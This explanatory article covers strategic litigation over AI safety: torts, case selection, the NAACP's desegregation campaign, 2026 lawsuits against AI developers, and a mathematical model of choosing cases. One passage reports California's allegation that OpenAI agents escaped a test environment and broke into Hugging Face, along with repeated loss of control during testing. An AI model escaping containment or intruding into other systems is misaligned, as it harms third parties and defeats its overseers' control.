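# Strategic Litigation for AI Safety: How Cases Are Chosen, How They Shift Norms, and Whether Courts Should Set the Rules

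## What strategic litigation is and how a lawsuit can make a rule

Strategic litigation means bringing or joining a lawsuit to change law, policy or behaviour beyond the dispute itself. Lawyers also call it impact litigation, public interest litigation or cause lawyering. The plaintiff, the person who sues, may want compensation, but someone on that side also wants the outcome to affect people outside the case. By late 2026 bereaved parents, campaign groups and at least ten American states had sued frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some wanted money, and others wanted judges to decide how those companies may build and test their models. Congress had passed no general law on the matter.

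A lawsuit is strategic because of its purpose, whether or not it succeeds. The Open Society Justice Initiative, in *Strategic Litigation Impacts* (2018), reserves the term for court action consciously aimed at changes beyond relief for the named plaintiff. By that test, a family's claim for damages is ordinary even if it leads a whole industry to redesign its products. A case can also become strategic midway. The organization's researchers found suits that began with small ambitions and were used to advance a cause once they reached a higher court. The strategy may even be to stay out of court. South Africa's Centre for Child Law decided against suing to ban corporal punishment in the home after four judges left the Constitutional Court at once. It did not know the new judges well and feared setting a bad precedent, an unfavourable decision that later courts must or may follow. Had it gone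 ahead, the suit would have been a test case, one that lawyers select because they expect its outcome to settle a question for many others.

Opponents of slavery used strategic litigation before it had a name. In *Somerset v Stewart* (1772) an English court freed James Somerset, an enslaved African man, and Amnesty International's *Going to court to protect the rights of refugees and migrants* describes the case as an important step towards abolition. In Brazil in the 1870s Luiz Gama, a former slave, filed many suits and helped to free more than 500 people. The method can also backfire. The Citizens Committee of New Orleans launched *Plessy v. Ferguson* to overturn Louisiana's segregation laws, but in 1896 the US Supreme Court upheld segregation. That precedent stood until *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), a set of five suits launched by the civil rights organisation NAACP. The Court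 held that laws segregating public schools by race were unconstitutional, though it took many more suits to dismantle the segregation.

### An imaginary case, from complaint to appeal

Suppose a man in Ohio asks an AI assistant how much of a painkiller he can take alongside his other medicines. The answer is wrong and sounds certain. He follows it, and his kidneys fail. He decides to sue the developer, a California company.

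He begins with a complaint, a document that sets out what happened, what he wants, and why the law entitles him to it. Because he and the company are from different states and he claims more than $75,000, he may file in a federal court, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's information service. His claims are torts, which are civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim money, called damages. Tort law is mostly state law and mostly common law, which judges have built up by deciding cases and which a legislature can change by statute.

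Two torts fit his story, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what he would have to prove for each:

- **Negligence.** The developer owed him a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. Causation has two parts here. The injury would not have happened without the breach, and it was close enough to the breach to be foreseeable. The level of precaution that a court expects of a reasonable company in the developer's position is the standard of care.
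- **Product liability.** The developer sold a product commercially, the product was defective when sold, and the defect caused his injury. He need not show carelessness. For an AI system the likeliest complaint is a design defect, a flaw in how the company designed the product that makes it unreasonably dangerous.

Neither is certain to succeed. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models, and found that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a "product" unless it came inside a physical one.

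He asks for compensatory damages, which cover his hospital bills, lost wages and pain. He may also ask for punitive damages if the company behaved egregiously. He can also request an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Real plaintiffs ask for both damages and an injunction. In May 2026, the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose after allegedly following ChatGPT's advice asked for damages and a pause in the rollout of a health product, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (CNA, 2026).

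A complaint contains only allegations, so it binds nobody, but other lawyers can and do copy it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, filed in June, alleges that minors were hooked on "a tool that feigns human compassion" to gather their data while no parent was watching. Iowa's October complaint repeats the whole accusation word for word, in a passage that Common Dreams quoted in *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*.

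The developer will probably first file a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law gives the plaintiff no claim even if everything in the complaint is true. It might also argue that he lacks standing, which requires a concrete injury that the court can remedy. His kidney failure easily meets this requirement, though someone who only fears a future AI accident may not.

If the judge lets the case proceed and writes an opinion explaining why an AI assistant can count as a product, that opinion binds no other court. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) explains that federal trial courts are the lowest level of the federal system, and the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a trial judge's decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case. Other judges may adopt the reasoning if it convinces them. A ruling can also decide less than its headline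 suggests. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to throw out a suit over a murder-suicide, which Legal Newsline reported under the headline *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the suit could run in parallel with a related one in state court, and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The Ohio man's lawyers can now ask what the company's testers knew about dangerous medical answers, and who approved the release anyway. Reporters have no right to attend the questioning, and the material does not automatically enter the trial record, but once lawyers use it in open court, anyone can use it. When Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026, OpenAI's president had to read his own diary entries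 to the jury. Within a month, Florida's lawyers quoted the diary in their complaint. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that a coalition of more than 50 organisations also cited evidence from the trial when it asked California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI over the company's restructuring.

After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, in which the judge decides without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. If that fails, the two sides will probably settle, with the company paying the man to drop his claim. The terms often stay secret, and both sides give up the right to appeal. A settlement sets no precedent because no court has answered the legal question. It may still change what the company does, either because the man insisted on new safeguards or because the company wants to avoid paying the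 next plaintiff. Axios noted in *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* that Character.AI and Google settled with the family of a 14-year-old in January 2026. That settlement ended any chance of an appellate ruling in the case.

In strategic litigation, unlike the ordinary kind, a settlement can defeat the purpose of the suit. A generous settlement is a good result for the man with failed kidneys, but an organisation that backed him in order to change the law has gained no ruling. Amnesty International knows this conflict from its own field. Van der Merwe and colleagues also observe that because most viable tort claims settle, judges get few occasions to make new tort law, and that years or even decades can pass between a filing and a final judgment.

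If he refuses to settle, a jury of six to twelve people hears the evidence and decides whether his claims are more likely true than not. If they award him $3 million, the developer has to pay him, but the verdict sets no precedent. Another jury in the same building could hear nearly the same facts next month and find for the company. The verdict does give lawyers on both sides a better idea of what similar claims are worth. Courts sometimes hold a bellwether trial, an early trial of one case from a large group, to give lawyers this information. California's state courts have already formed such a group by consolidating one of the murder-suicide claims with a dozen other cases against OpenAI.

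The Ohio case can make a rule only on appeal. Three judges review the record, hear no new witnesses and ask whether the trial judge made a legal error. If they hold in a published opinion that an AI assistant is a product, federal trial courts throughout that circuit (the region an appeals court covers) must follow that holding. The Supreme Court is unlikely to review the decision. According to U.S. Courts, federal appeals courts handle more than 50,000 cases a year, and the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100.

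Ohio decides whether an AI assistant is a product under its tort law. State courts are separate from the federal system and need not follow a federal appeals court's reading of their own state's law. Other things being equal, a campaigner who wants a lasting tort rule would therefore do better to win in a state appellate court. That rule would bind only courts in that state, though judges elsewhere could choose to adopt it.

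### Common law, statutes and the constitution

In the Ohio case, the judges applied common law. They took a general duty of reasonable care, or a general rule about defective products, and worked out what it requires of a new kind of company.

Courts also interpret statutes, and much of the current litigation depends on how they do so. Consumer protection statutes broadly prohibit deceptive or unfair business practices, so judges must decide whether they cover, for example, praising a chatbot's safety while knowing of its failures. Florida's suit rests partly on such a statute, under which the state can seek up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The parents in the overdose case rely on a newer California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defence that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously.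 How much that law limits developers' defences will depend on how judges interpret it.

A lawsuit can remove a rule through judicial review, the courts' power to set aside legislation or government acts as unlawful or unconstitutional. When the rule concerns AI safety, the plaintiff is usually a developer. A company that dislikes a state's AI safety statute can ask a federal court to strike it down, for instance as a violation of free speech. It can also argue pre-emption, the rule that a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

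These powers differ most in who can reverse the judges. A legislature can replace a tort ruling by statute, as Congress did for nuclear accidents in 1957 when it created a special liability and insurance regime. It can also override a court's reading of a statute by rewriting the statute, but it cannot undo a constitutional ruling with an ordinary law.

### Who sues, and over which harms

Injured people and their families have the most straightforward claims. Many hire commercial plaintiffs' firms; Edelson and Hagens Berman represent the two estates in the murder-suicide litigation. These firms typically take a share of what the client recovers, so they benefit from a large settlement. Public-interest law groups are more likely to want a change in the product too. Tech Justice Law (2026), one such group, announced three suits against OpenAI in October. In one, the family of a 15-year-old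 seeks damages and a restriction on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

Nonprofits can sue in their own name, or offer the judges expertise in someone else's case as a "friend of the court". Business rivals sue too, including Musk, who competes with OpenAI through SpaceX's AI division. Their motives may have little to do with safety, but the documents their lawsuits make public are just as useful to people who care about it.

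State attorneys general can also bring strategic lawsuits. Each US state has one, a chief legal officer who can sue in the state's name and is elected in most states. On 14 October 2026, eight of them, seven Republicans and one Democrat, sued OpenAI in their own states' courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Besides using consumer protection statutes, attorneys general can sue for public nuisance, usually defined as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public" (Kendrick, *Yale Law Journal*). The doctrine is centuries old and was once used against innkeepers who refused to feed travellers. More recently, governments have used it against tobacco and opioid companies. It appeals to states because the injury is to the public, so they can sue without first finding a victim like the man in Ohio.

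That helps to explain why public nuisance keeps appearing in suits about a different sort of harm. The family cases concern past injuries to particular people, such as an overdose, a suicide and a killing. Other plaintiffs worry about large-scale harm from more capable systems, such as cyberattacks or a permanent loss of human control. California's suit of 16 November 2026 falls somewhere between. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state alleges that about 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported. The state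 wants penalties and forfeited profits, and it also wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works.

Four nonprofits went further the same month, asking a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying any new models, as Boston 25 News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Florida had already asked its judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

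Plaintiffs with these fears have a good reason to ask for injunctions. Damages come after the injury, and a company can pay only what it has. If an accident would cost many times what the developer is worth, the threat of damages gives it little extra reason to prevent the harm it couldn't pay for.

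## Choosing the client, the facts and the court

Lawyers who want a ruling as well as a payment make most of their important choices before they file anything. Human rights litigators have written down how they make these choices. The consultancy ALT Advisory prepared its *Strategic Litigation Toolkit* for the Digital Freedom Fund, a European funder. The toolkit covers digital rights and also draws on Ben Batros and Tessa Khan, who advise climate litigators. The International Commission of Jurists' *Guide on strategic litigation for lawyers and civil society organizations* (2026) covers the immigration detention of children.

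Suppose a campaign group wants courts to hold that a developer must test a model's medical advice before releasing the model. The Ohio man with kidney failure is one of several injured people who have written to the group.

### From the rule to the risk of losing

The group starts by writing down the rule it wants and asking what would change if it won. The rule must be specific enough for a judge to accept or reject, such as that a developer breaches its duty of care by releasing a model without testing its medical advice. "AI should be safer" is too vague for a judge to rule on. Batros and Khan add that one case need not solve the whole problem. Its most useful result might be a document from discovery or a position the company has to take on the record, both of which are possible even if the plaintiff loses.

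Then the group looks for facts that leave the judge no way to decide the case without ruling on the legal question. The International Commission of Jurists suggests that lawyers who want to clarify a point of law pick a case in which nobody disputes the facts. If the Ohio man ignored two warnings and drank a bottle of whisky, a judge could find that the model's answer didn't cause his injury, and never reach the question of testing. A better test case would involve a woman who followed the answer exactly and whose doctor recorded why her kidneys failed.

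The client must also be able to withstand the strain of a lawsuit. The developer's lawyers may demand her medical records and years of her chats. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, interviewed twenty Australian litigators, advocates and scholars about suits over automated decisions. One solicitor told them that a case "takes over your life", and a barrister mentioned the airing of clients' "dirty laundry". ALT Advisory notes that an organisation suing in its own name can bear this more easily, while an individual client humanises the issue. In an American injury case, an organisation usually cannot sue in its own name, because the claim belongs to the person who was hurt.

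Winning may not protect the client either. In *A.D. v. Malta* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Malta had violated a young migrant's rights by detaining him. According to the International Commission of Jurists, the authorities then detained him again to remove him from the country. They also began detaining nearly all new arrivals for about two months.

Lawyers choose a court by reading its past decisions and looking at how it treats new arguments. They can also begin with a smaller request. In Botswana, ALT Advisory recounts, lawyers first litigated over the registration of a gay rights organisation and only later challenged the criminal ban on same-sex conduct, which the High Court struck down in 2019. Going to the wrong court first can weaken a later win, as it did for opponents of France's ban on face veils, who lost at the European Court of Human Rights before winning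 at a friendlier United Nations committee. In the medical-advice group's case, if the woman sues a California developer in another state's courts, the developer can usually move the case to federal court, where no ruling will bind the state's own judges. The developer generally can't do this if she sues in California's courts, which is one reason to sue OpenAI in San Francisco.

The group should draft the order it wants at the same time. ALT Advisory compares an order that bans all internet shutdowns with one that forbids one telecoms company from disconnecting customers on an unlawful government instruction. A judge is more likely to grant the second, but the government can then argue that its next instruction is lawful. A remedy can also be easy to grant but ineffective. For years, lawyers challenging ethnic profiling asked courts to order diversity training for police, but later studies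 found that isolated sessions didn't change how officers behaved.

Litigators in AI cases can now use the specialised framework in *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026). The Knight-Georgetown Institute says it is based on a review of nearly 100 earlier remedies. Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* reports that it covers harm prevention, harm mitigation and governance.

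Money affects the choice of case. Large law firms do free work, but many can't take a case against a big company because they already act for it. Commercial litigation funders, who pay the costs in return for a share of the proceeds, want a claim that yields damages. Several people Fraser and Stardust interviewed therefore preferred negligence claims to discrimination claims, which yield low damages in Australia. One said it was easier to prove that a hospital had been negligent than that it had been racist, even when prejudice caused the negligence. ALT Advisory warns that the obligations attached to grants can also push lawyers to file before a case is ready. The group will also need to pay experts to explain to a judge what adequate testing would have involved.

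Last, the group estimates how a loss would harm people outside the case. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) the US Supreme Court upheld a state's sodomy law, and gay Americans waited 17 years for the Court to overrule the decision. Australian activists tried to prosecute Aung San Suu Kyi, although she had immunity as a serving foreign minister. The High Court then ruled out all private prosecutions for war crimes, including those against less prominent defendants. A loss can also help. A Melbourne abortion clinic sued the city council for failing to stop harassment at its door, and lost. Politicians had been saying that the council was responsible. The solicitor Lizzie O'Shea told Fraser and Stardust that once the court held it wasn't, the politicians had to consider legislation.

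These writers agree on most of this but disagree about how far anyone can plan it. ALT Advisory wants lawyers to wait until a case is ripe, though it accepts that they sometimes can't. The International Commission of Jurists is more relaxed, observing that strategic litigation is often opportunistic. The disagreement over clients is sharper. ALT Advisory is wary of "searching" for the ideal litigant, but a human rights lawyer whom Fraser and Stardust interviewed runs "hackathons" where lawyers and technical people work out legal theories in advance. Litigators can then wait for a client who fits one of the theories, or go looking for one.

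The advice about facts also conflicts with Batros and Khan's. If nobody disputes the facts, there is less to learn from discovery. In AI cases the most important facts are often held inside the company, so a group that insisted on undisputed facts would pass over the cases from which it could learn most.

### How the NAACP got from law schools to primary schools

The NAACP's lawyers wanted to overturn *Plessy*, which let states segregate people as long as the separate facilities were equal. Charles Hamilton Houston, who led the campaign in the 1930s, began with law schools. Southern states ran Black primary schools, though poor ones, but most had no law school for Black students, so they failed *Plessy*'s test. Building one for a handful of applicants was expensive. Judges also had their own views on what makes a law school good, and white voters objected less to adults sharing a seminar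 than to small children sharing a classroom.

1. **Maryland, 1936.** The state had no law school for Black students and offered help with tuition elsewhere. Its highest court ordered the University of Maryland to admit Donald Murray. The ruling bound only Maryland.
2. **Missouri, 1938.** In *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* the US Supreme Court held that paying for Lloyd Gaines to study in another state was not equal treatment. Missouri set up a separate law school instead of admitting him. Gaines disappeared in 1939, and the suit ended without its client.
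3. **Texas, 1950.** Texas had also opened a separate law school after Heman Sweatt, a letter carrier, applied to the state university. It had five full-time professors to the university's 16, and about a quarter as many books. In *Sweatt v. Painter* the Court went beyond the numbers to reputation, tradition and influential alumni, which no state could supply to a new school.
4. **Oklahoma, 1950.** The university admitted George McLaurin to a doctoral programme but made him sit apart in class, in the library and in the cafeteria. He had the same teachers and the same books as everyone else. In *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents*, decided on the same day as *Sweatt*, the Court held that the separation itself impaired his education.
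5. **Primary schools, 1954.** After these wins Thurgood Marshall, Houston's successor, stopped asking for equal facilities and attacked segregation directly. In Topeka, Kansas, one of the five places in *Brown*, the trial court had found the Black and white schools substantially equal. The Supreme Court applied its reasoning from *Sweatt* and *McLaurin* to children, "with added force".

*McLaurin* was about as close to a controlled experiment as a real dispute gets. Oklahoma had removed every difference between its treatment of McLaurin and of white students except the segregation, so the judges had nothing else to rule on. Without *Sweatt* and *McLaurin*, the lawyers in Topeka would have had to ask for a much larger change in the law.

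The clients suffered for suing. Harry Briggs, the first named plaintiff in the South Carolina suit, lost his job at a service station. The sequence of cases was also less orderly than a list suggests. *The NAACP's Legal Strategy against Segregated Education* (1987), by the legal historian Mark Tushnet, describes lawyers who improvised around shortages of money, staff and willing plaintiffs. Houston and Marshall knew the rule they wanted and the rough order of attack, but they took the cases they could get, which fits the International Commission of Jurists' view better than ALT Advisory's.

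### When the client wants something else

Derrick Bell, who supervised hundreds of school desegregation suits for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund in the 1960s, argued in "Serving Two Masters" (1976) that civil rights lawyers had stopped listening to the families they represented. The lawyers sought racially balanced schools, if necessary by busing children across a city, because they believed states would never fund Black schools properly while white children studied elsewhere. By the 1970s many Black parents cared more about better teaching than about racial balance. In Atlanta, local Black leaders accepted a plan with little busing in exchange for senior posts in the school system, including the superintendent's. The national NAACP suspended the local officers who had agreed to it.

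Bell thought the way the suits were funded and organized explained this better than bad faith did. Donors, rather than the parents, paid the lawyers, and many donors believed in integration. Most suits were class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position, so a parent who disagreed had no practical way to dismiss the lawyer.

Nathaniel Jones, the NAACP's general counsel, defended its policy in a letter to the same journal. The strongest argument for his side is that a constitutional right belongs to each child, so a majority of parents can't give it up for the rest. Deborah Rhode, in "Class Conflicts in Class Actions" (1982), thought the problem extended beyond the lawyers Bell wrote about. Thousands of people rarely share a single view, and a lawyer who defers to "the community" still has to decide whom to ask. She wanted judges to learn much more about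 dissent within a class before approving a remedy. Rhode seems right that no lawyer can simply follow the wishes of a divided class, but a lawyer whose only client is a bereaved mother can't use that as a reason to disregard her wishes.

Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, the client decides whether to settle. She can authorise her lawyer in advance to refuse offers, but she can change her mind at any time. If a campaign group pays the fees, the client must give informed consent to the arrangement, and the group may not direct the lawyer's judgment. A lawyer who negotiates one settlement for several clients needs each client's written consent. In a class action, the judge can approve a settlement over some members' objections, but must first find it fair.

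A defendant can exploit these rules by offering a generous settlement to the plaintiff whose case threatens it most. The Australian welfare scholar Terry Carney told Fraser and Stardust that separate settlements helped delay an effective challenge to Robodebt, a government scheme that automatically issued wrongful debt notices to welfare recipients. Lawyers can't forbid a client to settle, so they try to choose clients who also want a ruling. They can also add a new legal argument to a conventional claim. Michael Rivette, a senior barrister, does this whenever it won't hurt the client. If the conventional claim fails, the new argument may give the client grounds for appeal.

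### Finding an AI case

In 2019 the Digital Freedom Fund brought together 48 European organisations worried about AI and human rights. In *Lowering the threshold for strategic litigation on AI and human rights*, Jansen Reventlow (2019) reported that many litigators wanted to sue but couldn't identify the issues or where to start.

Part of the difficulty is that victims often don't know AI played a role in harming them. An applicant scored badly by a landlord's software hears only that someone else got the flat. If a criminal uses a model to write the code that empties her bank account, she may never learn that a model was involved, or whose it was. Chatbot users know which product they used, and may still have the conversation on their phones. That is probably a large part of why the first wave of suits against frontier developers concerned conversations.

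Even then the developer holds most of the evidence. Families affected by the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account months earlier and that company leaders overruled about 12 employees who saw an imminent risk. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the families' law firm, Edelson, describes these allegations. A transcript on a phone could not reveal a decision to overrule employees. Sometimes families lack the transcript too. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after heavy use of a Character.AI chatbot, told the US Senate that the company withheld his last messages as trade secrets, according to the Tech Justice Law Project.

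Insiders are another source of evidence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit founded in 2024 by a commercial litigator, runs a fund that pays the legal costs of people who report AI safety problems, according to AIWI's *LASST*.

#### Who chooses the cases, and who pays

Garcia's suit, which Tech Justice Law filed in 2024, was the first wrongful death case against an AI chatbot company, according to the group's *Ensuring AI Safety*. The group applies old doctrines such as product liability and consumer protection to software, on the principle that conduct that is illegal for a person shouldn't become legal because a program does it. In 2025 the group was an initiative of Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit watchdog that took donations for it, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Donate Now*.

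Donations don't cover the full cost of litigation. Tech Justice Law has filed suits with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a commercial firm that represents families against technology companies, and with Susman Godfrey, a large trial firm. A Yale Law School project joined them for the overdose case. The nonprofit gets lawyers who can afford a long case. But firms that are paid a share of the damages can favor cases with large damages, so this arrangement gives little reason to sue over a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone.

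The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, openly chooses cases for their wider effect. Its *Policy in Action* page reports that it helped launch suits against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google, and describes them as "emblematic of trends across the AI and tech industry". The same page asks for donations. This raises a milder form of Bell's question, since donors and families may want different outcomes. Garcia settled, as she was entitled to. She has kept campaigning, and now wants Congress to require protections for children on every platform.

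In November 2025, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) listed 13 product liability suits against AI companies, seven of them filed against OpenAI on a single day. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, has since launched Exhibit AI, a free hub that tracks more than 200 AI cases of all kinds (*Dangerously close*). The hub is meant for lawyers, journalists and people harmed by AI, who may find a similar case there and realise that they have a legal claim too.

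#### Harms with and without a client

The strongest clients are the families of children and teenagers who died after long conversations with a chatbot. A jury can understand the injury, the parents have often kept the messages, and hardly any politicians will defend the product's behaviour. Some of the suits over ChatGPT involve such families. Others concern adults, such as a pastor, represented by Tech Justice Law, who survived a suicide attempt. The families of people killed by a chatbot user are also sympathetic, but their lawyers have to explain why the developer should be liable for someone else's crime.

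Wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, and refusals of jobs or housing, produce real victims too. Tech Policy Press' *AI Lawsuits Worth Watching* found that suits over these harms are mostly brought by single individuals and get far less press, though they may set influential precedents. Harms that fall lightly on millions of people are even harder to litigate, because each person has too little at stake to sue and the law deals badly with injuries to a group as a whole.

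Lawyers do not yet have a client for a case over the worst accidents that safety researchers worry about, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or permanently escaping human control. A Hawaii resident did ask a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of his state until OpenAI could demonstrate safety measures, arguing that advanced AI endangers everyone (*Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Scientific American). A plaintiff like him must first establish standing.

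Groups that care most about these risks have therefore looked for work that needs no client. In Musk's suit against OpenAI, LASST helped write a friend-of-the-court brief that presented the company's restructuring as a question of public safety. According to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), in another case it joined 28 scholars and civil society groups to defend a California law that makes developers disclose summaries of their training data. This work costs little, and the group has no client who could settle against its wishes, but someone else has chosen the facts, the court and the question.

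The alternative is to begin with the harms that do have clients and work outwards, as Houston did. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the chatbot death cases could lead to rules requiring companies to test models for specific harms before deployment. He conceded that this is narrower than the broad safety testing some people want, but thought it could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated". The comparison with the NAACP is limited, because Sweatt and the children of Topeka suffered under the same rule, so a win for him supplied most of the argument for them. A holding that a chatbot should not encourage a suicidal teenager would give much less guidance on how to test a model for bioweapons knowledge. It would help more if the court based it on a general duty to test for foreseeable dangers before release, so a lawyer who wants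 to extend the holding to other dangers has to plead that duty in the first case.

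## A mathematical model of case selection

Houston took the cases he could get. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) works out what a litigator could do with a free choice of cases and perfect knowledge of the judges. It treats case selection as a problem in machine learning theory, the mathematical study of how programs learn rules from examples.

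Each case is a point whose coordinates record its facts. A high court decides every case by a fixed rule, f∗, which gives the win to the plaintiff or the defendant. Lower courts can't see f∗. They see only who won the high court's past cases, and from those results they learn a rule of their own, f. The litigator would like lower courts to follow a third rule, g. She can't change the high court's mind, so all she can do is choose which cases it hears. She picks them to minimise

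Pr[ f(x) ≠ g(x) ],

the probability that a lower court decides a future case x differently from how she would. The future cases come from whatever mix she cares about, and who wins the cases she brings doesn't matter to her in itself. Dutz and colleagues compare this to a data poisoning attack, in which someone corrupts a machine learning system by adding training examples that are all correctly labelled but chosen to mislead.

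### Moving a liability line with two cases

The numbers in this example are invented and don't come from the paper. Let x measure the precautions a developer took before releasing a model, from 0 for none to 1 for every known precaution. The high court holds developers liable when x is below 0.5, and the litigator wants them held liable when x is below 0.7. A lower court copies the result of the high court ruling with the closest x, a method called nearest neighbour. If there is no ruling to copy, it finds the developer not liable. The x values of future cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

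The litigator first sues a developer at 0.45 and wins. With only one ruling to follow, lower courts hold even the most careful developer liable, which is more than she wanted. She then sues a developer at 0.95, knowing that she will lose. Lower courts now hold developers liable only below the midpoint of the two rulings, (0.45 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.70. This is the threshold she wanted, although the high court itself would excuse a developer at 0.6.

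Suppose instead that a developer at 0.55 gets to the high court first and wins. Plaintiffs can win there only below 0.5, so the midpoint can never pass (0.50 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.525, however many cases the litigator brings afterwards. Any defence win at 0.9 or below would make her goal impossible to reach.

| High court rulings so far | Where lower courts impose liability | Future cases decided against the litigator's wishes |
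|---|---|---|
| None | Nowhere | 70% |
| Plaintiff wins at 0.45 | Everywhere | 30% |
| Plaintiff wins at 0.45, loses at 0.60 | Below 0.525 | 17.5% |
| Plaintiff wins at 0.45, loses at 0.95 | Below 0.70 | 0% |
| Developer wins at 0.55, then plaintiff wins at 0.49 | Below 0.52 | 18% |

### Why choosing one case at a time fails

Dutz and colleagues make four observations about the one-dimensional model. The numbers that illustrate them here are again invented.

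**A loss can help.** The litigator agrees that the plaintiff at 0.95 should lose, but she can also gain from losing a case that she thinks the plaintiff deserves to win. If she can't find a case above 0.9, losing at 0.60 still cuts her error from 30% to 17.5%, because the loss stops lower courts from holding everyone liable. Real lawyers owe the plaintiff at 0.60 their best effort, so a deliberate loss is mainly an option for organisations suing in their own name.

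**Choosing cases greedily can do permanent damage.** Suppose lower courts start by holding everyone liable, the high court's line is at 0.2, and the litigator wants 0.4. Any defence win would cut her error from 60% to 40%, and a plaintiff's win would change nothing. If she picks the best single case, she might bring one at 0.45 and lose. The lower courts' line can then never pass 0.325, whereas a win at 0.15 and a loss at 0.65 would have put it at 0.4. The damage is permanent only because she wants a different line from the high court's. A litigator who shared the high court's view could repair it by bringing more cases close to that court's line.

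**Planning two cases ahead is not enough.** Let x now be the user's age. The litigator and the high court both want liability for harm to the youngest and oldest thirds of users, but not the middle third. Lower courts start by imposing liability for all ages. One win and one loss create a single dividing line, so removing liability for the middle third also removes it for one of the outer thirds, and the litigator gains nothing. With three cases, one in the middle of each third, she gets the rule she wants.

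**A campaign may have to worsen the law before improving it.** Suppose past rulings impose liability at 0 on a scale and excuse the defendant at 1, so lower courts draw the line at 0.5. The litigator and the high court accept that line but also want liability between 0.7 and 0.8. Lower courts therefore get 10% of the scale wrong by her standard. A win at 0.75 would extend liability up to 0.875 and raise that error to 27.5%. Any other single case would also increase it. After the win at 0.75, she needs losses at 0.65 and 0.85 to confine the exception to its band, and a win at 0.35 to restore the line at 0.5. Donors who judged the campaign by its first ruling would probably stop funding it.

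### Finding the best set of cases

A litigator with 100 candidate cases has more than 10^30 possible sets to choose from. When a single number describes each case, Dutz and colleagues find the best set with dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem out of stored answers to smaller ones:

1. Sort the candidates from the lowest x to the highest.
2. For each case j, calculate T(j), the smallest possible error if j is the rightmost case she brings. Either she brings j alone, or some case i is the nearest one she brings on its left. With i, the error is T(i), minus the error to the right of i without j, plus the error to the right of i with j. T(j) is the lowest figure among all these options.
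3. Find the smallest T(j) and compare it with the error from bringing no cases at all. If bringing cases is better, trace back through the stored answers to recover the set.

This works because a ruling at j doesn't affect how lower courts treat anything to the left of i. The algorithm considers each pair of candidates once, so its running time grows with the square of the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, it makes about 5,000 comparisons. If a group can afford only three cases, for example, the algorithm can handle that limit with a larger table.

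Most disputes turn on more than one fact. In the second version of the model each case has d coordinates, such as precautions and severity of harm, and every rule is a flat boundary (a straight line when d is 2). Lower courts use a support vector machine, which picks the boundary with the widest gap between itself and the nearest ruling on either side. The tilt of a boundary reflects how much weight each fact gets. To compare two tilts, draw an arrow at right angles to each boundary, pointing to the side where plaintiffs win, and measure the angle between the arrows. If the litigator can bring any case she likes, she can achieve her goal exactly in two situations:

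- The angle is more than 0 and less than 90 degrees, no earlier ruling lies in the region where f∗ and g disagree, and none lies exactly on her boundary.
- The boundaries are parallel, with plaintiffs winning on the same side, and no earlier ruling lies closer to hers than the distance between the two. In the precautions example that distance is 0.2, so there must be no rulings between 0.5 and 0.9.

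At 90 degrees or more, no set of cases works. When the goal is achievable, two cases are enough. If the boundaries cross, she picks a point where they meet and brings one case just to each side of her own boundary. The high court decides both as she wishes, and they lie so close together that they alone determine the widest gap. If she must choose from a fixed pool of real disputes, she needs at most d + 1 of them to reach any achievable boundary, but finding the right ones takes far longer as d grows. With 100 disputes and five facts, there are more than a billion sets to check.

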